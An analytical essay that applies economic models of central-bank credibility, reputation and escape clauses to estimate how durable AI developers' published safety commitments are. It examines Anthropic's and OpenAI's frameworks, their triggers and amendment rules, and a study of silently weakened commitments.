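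To allow for this, let s be the chance that the author would choose the same rule again, so that α = (1 − s) exp(−C/g). Suppose two developers both have g = 1. The first has a rule with C = 2.4 and is always tempted to some degree to change it (s = 0). The second has a rule with C = 0.1 but is content with it 90% of the time (s = 0.9). Both rules lapse at 9% a quarter, so no amount of data from this period could distinguish them. If a model then reaches the trigger, g rises to 3, and neither developer is content any longer (s = 0), the lapse rate becomes 45% for the first developer's rule and 97% for the second's.

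The way an author reasons may also lead it to keep a rule it is tempted to break. In the flood-plain example, the government's problem comes from asking what is best now that the houses are there. It could instead ask which rule it would have wanted settlers to expect if it had chosen long before any of them built, and follow that rule today. Economists call this the timeless perspective.

In the earlier example of a cost-push shock, a bank that reconsiders in the second quarter ends the recession at once. A bank with the timeless perspective continues the recession, because firms held their prices down in the first quarter in the expectation that it would. A bank starting afresh sets x = −επ, while one with the timeless perspective sets the *change* in x equal to −επ, even in its first quarter in charge.

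Schaumburg and Tambalotti note that if every new central banker reasoned this way, their model would give the optimal stationary policy at any value of α. Bankers would still get chances to revise the policy, perhaps every other quarter, but each would continue their predecessor's policy.

Nothing in the model makes anyone reason like this, and the bank in the second quarter would still do better by starting afresh. Debortoli and Nunes point out that the timeless perspective amounts to assuming that default never occurs, which is why they set it aside when studying promises that sometimes fail. An outsider who relies on this perspective is relying on the character of the rule's author. The perspective also allows any exception that the author would have written in at the start, so it would not freeze the rule.

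### Being believed next time

Future trust is a more ordinary reason to keep a promise, and Barro and Gordon worked out how much it can support. In their model the bank's cost in each period is

z = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit of inflation that people did not expect. Take a = 1 and b = 4. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the cost is 0. If they expect zero and the bank delivers 4%, its best choice, the cost is −8, so the bank gains 8 by cheating. If they expect 4% and get it, as happens under discretion, the cost is 8.

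Suppose that people who have been fooled expect the worst for one period and then trust the bank again. Cheating then costs the bank 8 in the next period, which is worth 8β today, where β is the discount factor. Since β is below 1, the gain always exceeds the loss, and a promise of zero inflation can't survive. The bank can, however, keep a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly announce is

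π\* = (b/a)(1 − β)/(1 + β)

With β = 0.9 this is 0.2%, and with β = 0.5 it is 1.3%. A bank that doesn't care about the future at all (β = 0) can't promise better than 4%.

In this equilibrium the bank never breaks its word, because it promises only what it will want to deliver. Barro and Gordon extend the idea to a bank whose temptation varies from period to period. Its best credible rule permits higher inflation in emergencies but requires unusually low inflation in calm times, even if that causes a recession. The bank uses the calm times to build the trust it will use up in emergencies. An author with a perfect record may therefore be very reliable, or may have written rules that require little of it when the temptation is strongest.

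The promise of zero inflation fails in this example only because people forgive so quickly. With β = 0.9, two periods of distrust would sustain it, since 0.9 + 0.81 is more than 1. Barro and Gordon note that a policymaker who could restore a lost reputation at once would have no reason to protect it. Likewise, a developer has no reason to protect its reputation if it can drop a safety rule, publish a new one the next day and find that people rely on it just as much as before.

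Chari and Kehoe (1990) give a more general condition in *Sustainable Plans*. In their economy, households decide how much to save, and then the government sets the tax on their savings. In the worked example, savings double in value. A government that could bind itself would tax them at 50%, which leaves savers no worse off than if they had consumed everything at once, and households would save all they could. But households save nothing if they don't trust the government, because they expect it to take everything.

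The best plan can survive without any binding device if

β/(1 − β) × (Uʳ − Uˢ) ≥ Uᵈ − Uʳ

Here Uʳ is welfare per period under the best plan, Uˢ is welfare per period when nobody trusts the government, and Uᵈ is welfare in the one period when the government seizes the savings of people who trusted it. The left-hand side is C, the value today of the trust the government would lose from the next period on, and the right-hand side is G. A government that is patient enough always meets the condition. In the example, a discount factor of about 0.1 is enough, which is very impatient by ordinary standards.

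In this model, households stop saving because they expect to lose their savings, not to punish the government, which each household is too small to influence. Similarly, breaking a rule could harm a developer even if engineers and customers don't organise a boycott, as long as they stop relying on its next rule.

The condition also depends on having a future to protect. If everyone knows which period is the last, the government will seize savings in that period, so nobody saves. The government then has no trust to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Chari and Kehoe confirm that with a finite horizon, only the outcome without trust remains. A developer that is about to run out of money, or is convinced that its next model will settle the competition, is in a position close to that of a government in its last period.

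### How much can reputation explain?

Reputation is limited as an explanation because it can support almost any outcome. In Chari and Kehoe's example, once the discount factor reaches 0.48, every level of welfare between the best plan and no trust at all can persist. Barro and Gordon find a different equilibrium for each length of time that people might stay distrustful, and admit that they have no satisfactory way to choose between them.

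The lapse rate, α, depends heavily on how long the public withholds its trust after a lapse, which the theory does not determine. In the cost-push illustration, where β is 0.99 per quarter, the bank gains 0.105 times the square of the shock by abandoning its plan in the quarter after a shock. If it then lost the public's trust for one quarter, its loss would be about 0.136 times the variance of the shocks. It would therefore abandon its plan after any shock larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, which makes α around 25% if shocks follow a bell curve. If it lost trust for ever, the loss would be a hundred times as large, and only a shock of more than 11 standard deviations would lead it to abandon the plan. Such a shock will never come, so α would be practically zero. These figures are rough because they ignore that the public would see such lapses coming.

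Debortoli and Nunes avoid this approach because it requires a great many people to coordinate on the same response. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, separately object that the inflation bias in Barro and Gordon's model is distinct from time inconsistency in the dynamic sense. This is a fair point, since Barro and Gordon's bank wants extra output in every period, whereas Schaumburg and Tambalotti's is tempted only by the chance to escape the unfinished part of a plan. Barro and Gordon's numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to safety rules, though comparing today's gain with tomorrow's lost trust makes sense in both settings.

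People also have to notice when the author breaks the rule. Stokey observes that reputation breaks down less often when the public can monitor a policy more closely. Barro and Gordon sketch the reason. If inflation depends partly on luck, people can't tell whether a bad result means the central bank cheated. They therefore withdraw trust whenever inflation passes some level, and sometimes punish an honest bank, which makes very long punishments wasteful. Reputation gives a safety rule little protection if nobody outside the company can check whether the company follows it, however much people would mind if they knew of a breach.

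### An author who can improve its own odds

So far the temptation has come from outside. Debortoli and Nunes also studied a government that can influence how likely its plan is to last. They reason that more capital means more output, and that voters re-elect governments when output is high. The chance of keeping the plan is

P(k) = 1 − 1/((k/k̃)^ρ + 1)

where k is the capital stock, k̃ is the level at which the chance is one half, and ρ sets how steeply the chance responds. They chose ρ = 30, which is very steep. With 5% more capital than k̃ the plan has an 81% chance of surviving the year, and with 5% less it has an 18% chance.

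To make its plan more likely to survive, the government cuts the average tax on capital from 16.3% to 15.3%. The capital stock grows by about 4%, and the plan's average chance of survival rises from 50% to 74%. Households would not bring this about on their own, because no single household can affect the total capital stock. The gain over discretion is worth 2.6% of private consumption. With a smaller ρ, the government would have less influence over the plan's survival, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real country.

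The mechanism does seem relevant to AI developers. A developer that builds the required safeguards a year before any model needs them will find the rule easy to follow when it is triggered. Another developer may have published an identical policy but find it very hard to follow because it has promised customers a release date or borrowed money against it. Early spending on safeguards is therefore some evidence that a rule will last, although it doesn't change the rule's text or how hard the rule is to revise.

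### Escape clauses

Authors know that some temptations will be too strong to resist, and for good reasons. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, consider a central bank that faces occasional events nobody can plan for, such as wars, market panics and major inventions. They propose that it follow a simple rule in normal times and override it in abnormal ones, at a fixed cost to itself each time. The cost might be a smaller bonus or, as they put it, "endless Congressional testimony". If society sets it sensibly, neither too low nor too high, the bank overrides the rule only when a shock exceeds some threshold θ. The chance that it follows the rule is then

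q = P(|shock| ≤ θ)

This is the survival test again, with the size of the shock standing in for the temptation.

Such a rule still has most of its intended effect on expectations if people expect exceptions to be rare. In their model, average money growth is (1 − q)k/(a + q). Here k is how far the bank would like to push output above the level that wage bargains aim for, and a is the weight on stable prices. With a = 1 and q = 0.9, the rule removes 95% of the excess money growth that discretion would bring.

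Flood and Isard warn that this doesn't justify announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously. The rule has to be precise, or nobody can tell when the bank has overridden it. They complain that central banks announced targets as wide ranges, switched from one measure of money to another, and sometimes had several targets that they couldn't control independently. Cross-examination by politicians deters little under those conditions. A vague rule has a low C because its author can depart from it without appearing to.

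In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's version, the bank makes a new commitment after a large shock, whereas Flood and Isard's bank uses its discretion for as long as the abnormal conditions last. Someone relying on a safety rule may therefore get a revised rule in the first case and have no rule for the time being in the second.

An escape clause in a safety framework differs slightly from Flood and Isard's override, because the developer faces little or no penalty for a departure that the text permits. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals lowers C in that situation and is meant to leave it high in all others. How well this works depends on who decides whether the situation has arisen. If the developer decides alone, it will be most inclined to find that the situation has arisen when G is large.

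Lohmann's 1992 model adds a second decision-maker. As *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* summarises it, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and it can overrule the banker but incurs a loss by doing so. The government therefore benefits from overruling only after a large shock. The banker knows this and, when a shock is large enough, accommodates the government to avoid being overruled, so the bank responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

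The banker in that model can go without ever being overruled and still give in whenever the pressure is great. A developer's safety team could do something similar. If it expects management to rewrite a rule that would block an important model, it may interpret the rule loosely enough that no rewrite is needed. Karnofsky felt a similar pressure at Anthropic, though he thinks the company's decisions were reasonable. Counting revisions would not reveal that a rule had been weakened in this way.

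### What a record of survival is worth

Each opportunity to revise a rule puts a limit on C. If the author wanted to drop the rule and the temptation was of size G, then C was at least G if the rule survived and less than G if it lapsed. When a rule has survived twenty opportunities with almost nothing at stake, its record shows only that C is greater than some very small amount.

Surviving one quarter of strong temptation can be better evidence that a rule has a high C than surviving many quarters of weak temptation. Suppose an assessor thinks a rule is equally likely to have C = 3 or C = 0.1. If the rule survives eight quarters with a mean temptation of 0.01, the two probabilities stay within a fraction of a percentage point of 50%, because the rule would almost certainly have lasted with either value. If it instead survives a single quarter with a mean temptation of 3, the probability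 that C is 3 rises to 95%, because a rule with C = 0.1 would have had only a 3% chance of surviving.

An assessor has to estimate G, the temptation to break the rule, and what a developer visibly gives up by following the rule may overstate it. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 suggests that its framework can withstand real pressure, but the company might have wanted to slow down anyway after the security incident. The temptation it resisted was the value of the delayed work minus whatever it gained in security, and outsiders can only guess at that difference.

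Strict-looking rules call for particular care because they may last partly thanks to the conditions in which they were adopted. Cukierman and colleagues argue that governments make strong commitments only once they have a good chance of keeping them. In 1991, Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law and required a vote of Congress to devalue. At the time, it had its strongest budget in twenty years and a record trade surplus, and the peg's survival for some time afterwards was partly due to those conditions. Argentina gave up the peg in January 2002, during a financial crisis.

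Evidence about C can also go out of date. In February 1986, Brazil fixed its exchange rate and froze wages and prices to stop inflation of more than 20% a month. Shortages and black markets followed, and the trade balance worsened, but the government changed nothing until after the November election. Cukierman and colleagues attribute the delay to the political damage of going back on the announcement. An observer in October could have correctly concluded that abandoning the peg would damage the government politically, but that conclusion would no longer have held after the vote.

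## Reading a framework: what it promises and who may change it

Outsiders can't observe how tempted a developer will be to drop a safety rule (G) or what it would lose by doing so (C). But developers publish their frameworks, and the wording is evidence about both. A reader should look for the trigger, the action promised, the strength of the verb, the escape clauses, the amendment procedure, and who judges compliance.

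### What the six points reveal

The trigger and the action are mostly evidence about G. The trigger shows when the temptation will rise, and the action shows by how much. Writing a report takes some staff time, while a developer that halts training could lose its lead over competitors.

A vague trigger also lowers C. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. One is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could roughly check that from release dates and test scores. The other is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and experts could argue for a long time about whether a model qualified.

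The verb matters because a developer that wrote "we will" can't fall short without breaking its word or publicly amending the pledge, while one that wrote "we aim to" can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 text, Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Weaker wording isn't always a fault, and GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. People who read a weak verb correctly won't rely on the pledge, so they lose less if the developer changes course.

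If a framework has an escape clause, a reader should ask how rarely its conditions occur, how easily outsiders can verify them, and whether they tend to occur when G is high, as competitive pressure does.

The amendment procedure sets the part of C that doesn't depend on reputation. A reader can assess this part by checking how many people must agree to a change, whether any of them are outside management, and how much notice the public gets. It also helps to check which details are outside the framework, since staff may be able to edit a test plan or a list of goals without following the procedure.

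The judge matters because a developer that judges itself can hide a breach or interpret a rule loosely instead of amending it.

### Anthropic's policy, version 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. A table in the policy sets out four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research. For each threshold, one column lists Anthropic's own plans and another lists its recommendations for the whole industry.

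The recommendations are more demanding than the plans. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. But the company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally" because of competition. Its own plans at that threshold are to complete ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish reports that outsiders review. None of the plans at any threshold includes a delay.

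Anthropic writes "we will" throughout much of the column of plans, but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. Some of them come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will grade itself. It must keep a Roadmap, publish a redacted version and report whether it meets the goals. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it can't achieve them.

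The policy does contain firm rules, mostly about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must also describe how its capabilities and protections compare with theirs, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These rules require little sacrifice compared with a halt in training, so G is usually low and the rules may well last. G could be higher if a report contained something embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

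#### Who may change it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

This procedure gives the Board a veto, but the Trust can only advise, and Anthropic could remove a rule the same day it tells the public. Judging by how often Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, the procedure doesn't seriously hinder changes, at least those the company's leaders agree on.

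The Trust has more power elsewhere in the policy. It can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. When a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies already pose, both the Board and the Trust must approve the report. But as the amendment rule is written, the Board could remove these powers after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected.

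Anthropic names nobody who has to approve changes to the Roadmap. A Roadmap goal therefore has a lower C than a rule in the policy, even apart from its weaker wording.

#### Who decides whether a threshold has been met

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the automated-research threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, with still greater acceleration likely if the trend continues. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, the combined gain would rise from 9 times to 81 times.

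Anthropic decides whether this has happened. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, together with the chief executive, has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of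 the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. When a measurement is this close, the outcome can depend more on who judges it than on the number in the rule.

Anthropic then declared the threshold met on November 10, in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the rule allows for expectations, but Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check them.

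In a July edit, Anthropic ruled that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the edit did not put the trigger out of reach, though a suspicious reader could have taken it for an attempt to do so as the trigger got closer.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

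Anthropic's promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy and apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of the three also require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence that sets off the commitment | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
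| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

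The commitment about being in the lead is hard to trigger because Anthropic needs clear evidence that something is *not* happening inside other companies, which usually keep their unreleased models secret. Merely suggestive evidence is not enough. A delay is much easier to end, because Anthropic only has to stop believing that its lead is significant.

It also limits how much Anthropic would have to give up. A company six months ahead might have to spend most of that lead on safety, but it wouldn't have to fall behind. That keeps G lower than under an unconditional promise to pause, which makes the commitment more likely to survive if it ever applies.

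The commitment to match careful competitors covers the case where rivals are close behind or ahead. Because it applies only if "every" competitor with a highly capable model is careful, a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If several developers adopted the same commitment while none could yet argue convincingly that its models were safe, none would have to delay, since each would be waiting for evidence about the others. The commitment can therefore help keep a group of developers careful only if they already are.

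Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor is close and careless. This may be the most likely situation, and it is probably where G is highest, because a delay would help the competitor that worries Anthropic most. Like the central bank that announces only the inflation rate it will later want to deliver, Anthropic has promised to delay mainly where delaying would be bearable. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that describes its attitude, and it would be hard to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

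The commitment to adopt better safeguards doesn't depend on a highly capable model, so it could apply at any time, and the condition about cost keeps G low. Its main weakness is that outsiders would have trouble telling a significant effort from a token one.

After the November declaration, Anthropic may meet the first half of the condition about being in the lead, because the commitment covers models it "will imminently develop". Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company means or when it expects them, so an outsider can't tell how imminent they are. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

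### OpenAI's framework and its adjustment clause

OpenAI divides its promises between two documents. It uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. But when it published that framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond the law. If a promise appears in only one of the two documents, it matters which, because a regulator may be able to enforce one and not the other.

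The 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework predates the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

The most demanding rule in that text concerns models at the Critical level. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore ends once OpenAI has written down what is required. A separate rule then requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The halt also appears in a column headed "guidelines", which weakens the requirement. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards this required. Whether OpenAI complied with the halt depends on when it had specified those safeguards and what development it did before then.

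The word *sufficiently* is also a weak point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, says that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the promise about safeguards, since two people could disagree widely about how much remaining risk is sufficiently small. It applies less to the triggers, several of which are fairly specific.

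#### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's escape clause about less careful rivals applies separately to each area of capability. To use it, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, acknowledge the adjustment, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that comparison.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose two developers had identical clauses and one had weaker safeguards. The stricter developer could move down towards the other, but never to its level, and the weaker one couldn't use the clause to loosen its safeguards while its rival was still more careful. The clause doesn't protect against a third company willing to release models with no safeguards, because the minimum it sets falls as the least careful developer's safeguards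 weaken.

The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous. If anyone can already use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, relaxing the protections on a second model of similar ability adds less danger. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, at a time when it may be losing customers to a less restricted product. But it must announce the adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object, so C stays above zero.

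Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly, so a reader watching for an announcement that it has used its escape clause could miss a similar change made in an ordinary release decision.

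Anthropic also takes into account the risks that rivals already pose, but it doesn't promise to stay ahead of the least careful company. Its Board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report when such reasoning plays a major role, whereas OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about safeguards, with oversight from a Board committee.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
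|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For a delay: a model past the automated-research threshold, plus evidence about competitors | A model at the High or Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| Action promised | Delay until risk is contained, or until protections match those of careful competitors | High: security controls, and for most risks safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
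| Strength of the verb | "Will" for delays and reports; goals in the Roadmap; no commitment to the industry-wide recommendations | "Require" and "halt", but under the heading of guidelines, with safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce risk |
| Escape clauses | No required delay if a close competitor is careless; a delay can end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a comparable system without them, subject to conditions |
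| Amendment procedure | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; Board approves after consulting the Trust; no notice period | Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates; OpenAI lists key changes in a log |
| Judge of compliance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a Board committee oversees |

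OpenAI's triggers depend only on what its own models can do, so they are more likely to take effect than Anthropic's promises to delay, and more likely to do so when G is high. Neither company lets an outsider decide whether it has reached a trigger.

### Goals, descriptions and exceptions

People often mistake a goal for a rule, especially when the developer meets it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gave a target date of January 1, 2027, and stated only "moderate confidence" of success. The company reached the goal in October, almost three months early. This is good evidence that it takes the Roadmap seriously, but missing the date would not have broken a rule, provided the company reported the failure.

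OpenAI's plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, could mislead a reader in the same way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A reader who remembered only "should be required" might later accuse OpenAI of dropping a rule it had never adopted.

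A description of current practice is not a promise either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, explains how the company uses sandboxes (isolated computing environments), monitoring and other protections between training and release. It helps readers judge how careful OpenAI was at the time, but doesn't by itself oblige the company to keep those protections. Anthropic was more explicit in October 2024, when it published detailed plans for future safeguards, including planting fake model weights to catch intruders, and labelled them "non-binding".

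Under Anthropic's current policy, when a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or report any noteworthy change, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. A customer who relies on a protection therefore can't count on Anthropic keeping it, but can expect to learn eventually if Anthropic drops it.

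A forecast can also be misread as a commitment. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. When it designated Astra as Critical, it had announced a rewrite, but the 2025 text was apparently still in force. Its forecast was wrong, which is a reason to doubt its planning, but it didn't break a commitment.

If OpenAI lowered a safeguard after a rival's release and met all the conditions in its escape clause, it would be following its framework, not breaching it. Critics could still argue that the clause was too generous or that OpenAI had misjudged the risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's earlier policy always included language about revising key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding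 itself to keep its commitments regardless.

Someone who took a job or drafted a law believing that a safeguard would stay is let down whether the developer breaks its promise or uses an escape clause to drop the safeguard. A forecast of how long a safeguard will last should therefore include the chance that the developer uses an escape clause, even though using one should not be recorded as a broken promise.

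Breaches can be mundane. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it also hadn't designed the tests to establish a safety margin the policy called for, because its methods couldn't measure one with confidence. Anthropic judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, it replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement to estimate how much further a model's abilities might grow.

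## Estimating the lapse rate from past revisions

*How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?* (Debortoli and Lakdawala, 2016) estimates a probability of q = 0.81 that the US Federal Reserve keeps its plan from one quarter to the next. That means a lapse rate of 19% a quarter, so a plan lasts about five quarters on average.

The Fed doesn't publish its plan in enough detail for anyone to look up when it changed, so Debortoli and Lakdawala inferred the lapses from economic data. They took a standard model of the US economy and added a central bank that wants stable inflation, output near its natural level and gradual changes in interest rates. While the bank follows a plan, it keeps its earlier promises, such as a promise to prolong a recession after an oil shock has passed. When it drops the plan, those promises stop affecting what it does, so interest rates, inflation and output suddenly depend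 less on the past. Debortoli and Lakdawala looked for such breaks in seven quarterly series from 1966 to mid-2012 and estimated which values of q best fit the data, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. They also let the economy switch between calm and turbulent periods, because otherwise a run of large shocks could look like an abandoned plan.

The estimate is fairly precise, with a 90% probability that q lies between 0.78 and 0.85. Leaving out the financial crisis hardly changes it, and neither does starting the data in 1979, although many people believe the Fed became much more reliable once Volcker took over. A different treatment of price shocks lowers the estimate to 0.73.

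In this model, going from discretion to full commitment would be worth as much as cutting inflation permanently by 1.2 points. A Fed with q = 0.81 gets only about a tenth of that gain, whereas the simple oil-shock illustration would have put its share at about 80%. The richer model includes capital, habits and wages that all adjust slowly, which may make it more like the tax economy, where most of the gain from commitment comes when q is already high.

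### When the Fed changed its mind

For each quarter, the method also gives the probability that the Fed made a new plan (a "re-optimisation"). This probability exceeds 50% in five quarters and is between 40% and 50% in two more.

| Quarter | Probability of a new plan | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1969 | Over 50% | Arthur Burns was about to become chairman |
| Early 1979 | Over 40% | Volcker became chairman that summer |
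| Third quarter of 1980 | Over 50% | The Fed reversed policy during the year, and Volcker's disinflation became credible only afterwards |
| Late 1984 | Over 50% | Possibly the end of an experiment with targeting bank reserves |
| Third quarter of 1989 | Over 50% | Close to December 1988, a turning point that earlier research had identified |
| Early 1993 | Over 40% | A year later, the Fed began announcing its interest-rate target |
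| Late 2008 | Over 50% | Interest rates reached zero and the Fed began buying long-term assets |

The arrivals of Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke aren't among the lapses, which supports treating a change of leadership as an opportunity to revise a plan rather than as a lapse in itself. The lapses of the 1970s and 1980s made policy looser than the Fed had planned, while those of 1993 and 2008 made it tighter.

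A lapse rate of 19% implies about 35 lapses in 186 quarters, yet the method identifies only seven likely dates. Debortoli and Lakdawala explain that in calm times the Fed has few outstanding promises, so keeping the plan and dropping it lead to nearly the same policy. The estimated probability of a lapse therefore stays near its average of 20%. Calm periods provide almost no information about whether the Fed kept its plan, and the same is true for a safety rule that has never come near its trigger.

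They also tested whether the state of the economy predicted the lapses, which would be evidence against a constant rate. Seven economic variables together narrowly failed to predict them at the 10% significance level. This only weakly supports a constant rate, because the probability they were trying to predict barely changes in most quarters.

### Reading lapses from the text

AI developers write their plans down, so anyone can look for lapses by comparing consecutive versions. Zhu did this in September 2026. Seven of the twelve developers with a framework had published more than one version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs line by line and recorded 710 commitment instances, counting a promise once for each pair in which it appeared.

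A commitment here is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. New commitments formed a sixth category. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly they must act, what they disclose or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is therefore material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength isn't. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including" but not if it begins with "for example".

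Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, developers had weakened, removed or relocated 230, or 75%. Weakening accounted for most of the changes in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's 2026 update, Meta's 2026 revision and one small xAI update. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

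| What the developer's account conveys | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | Meta's changelog records that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| Only the kind of commitment affected | 134 | DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability definitions, and in one of them it had removed a doubling of AI progress as the example of substantial acceleration |
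| Nothing | 118 | OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access, keeping only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It is 64% (252 out of 392) on a strict reading, which counts the second and third rows, and 30% on a lenient reading, which counts only the third.

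Longer accounts weren't much better at identifying what had changed. Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words but identified only 28 of 86 material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers alluded to weakenings about as often as to strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear what had happened when they weakened a rule. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be most interested in the new features.

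### How reliable are the codes?

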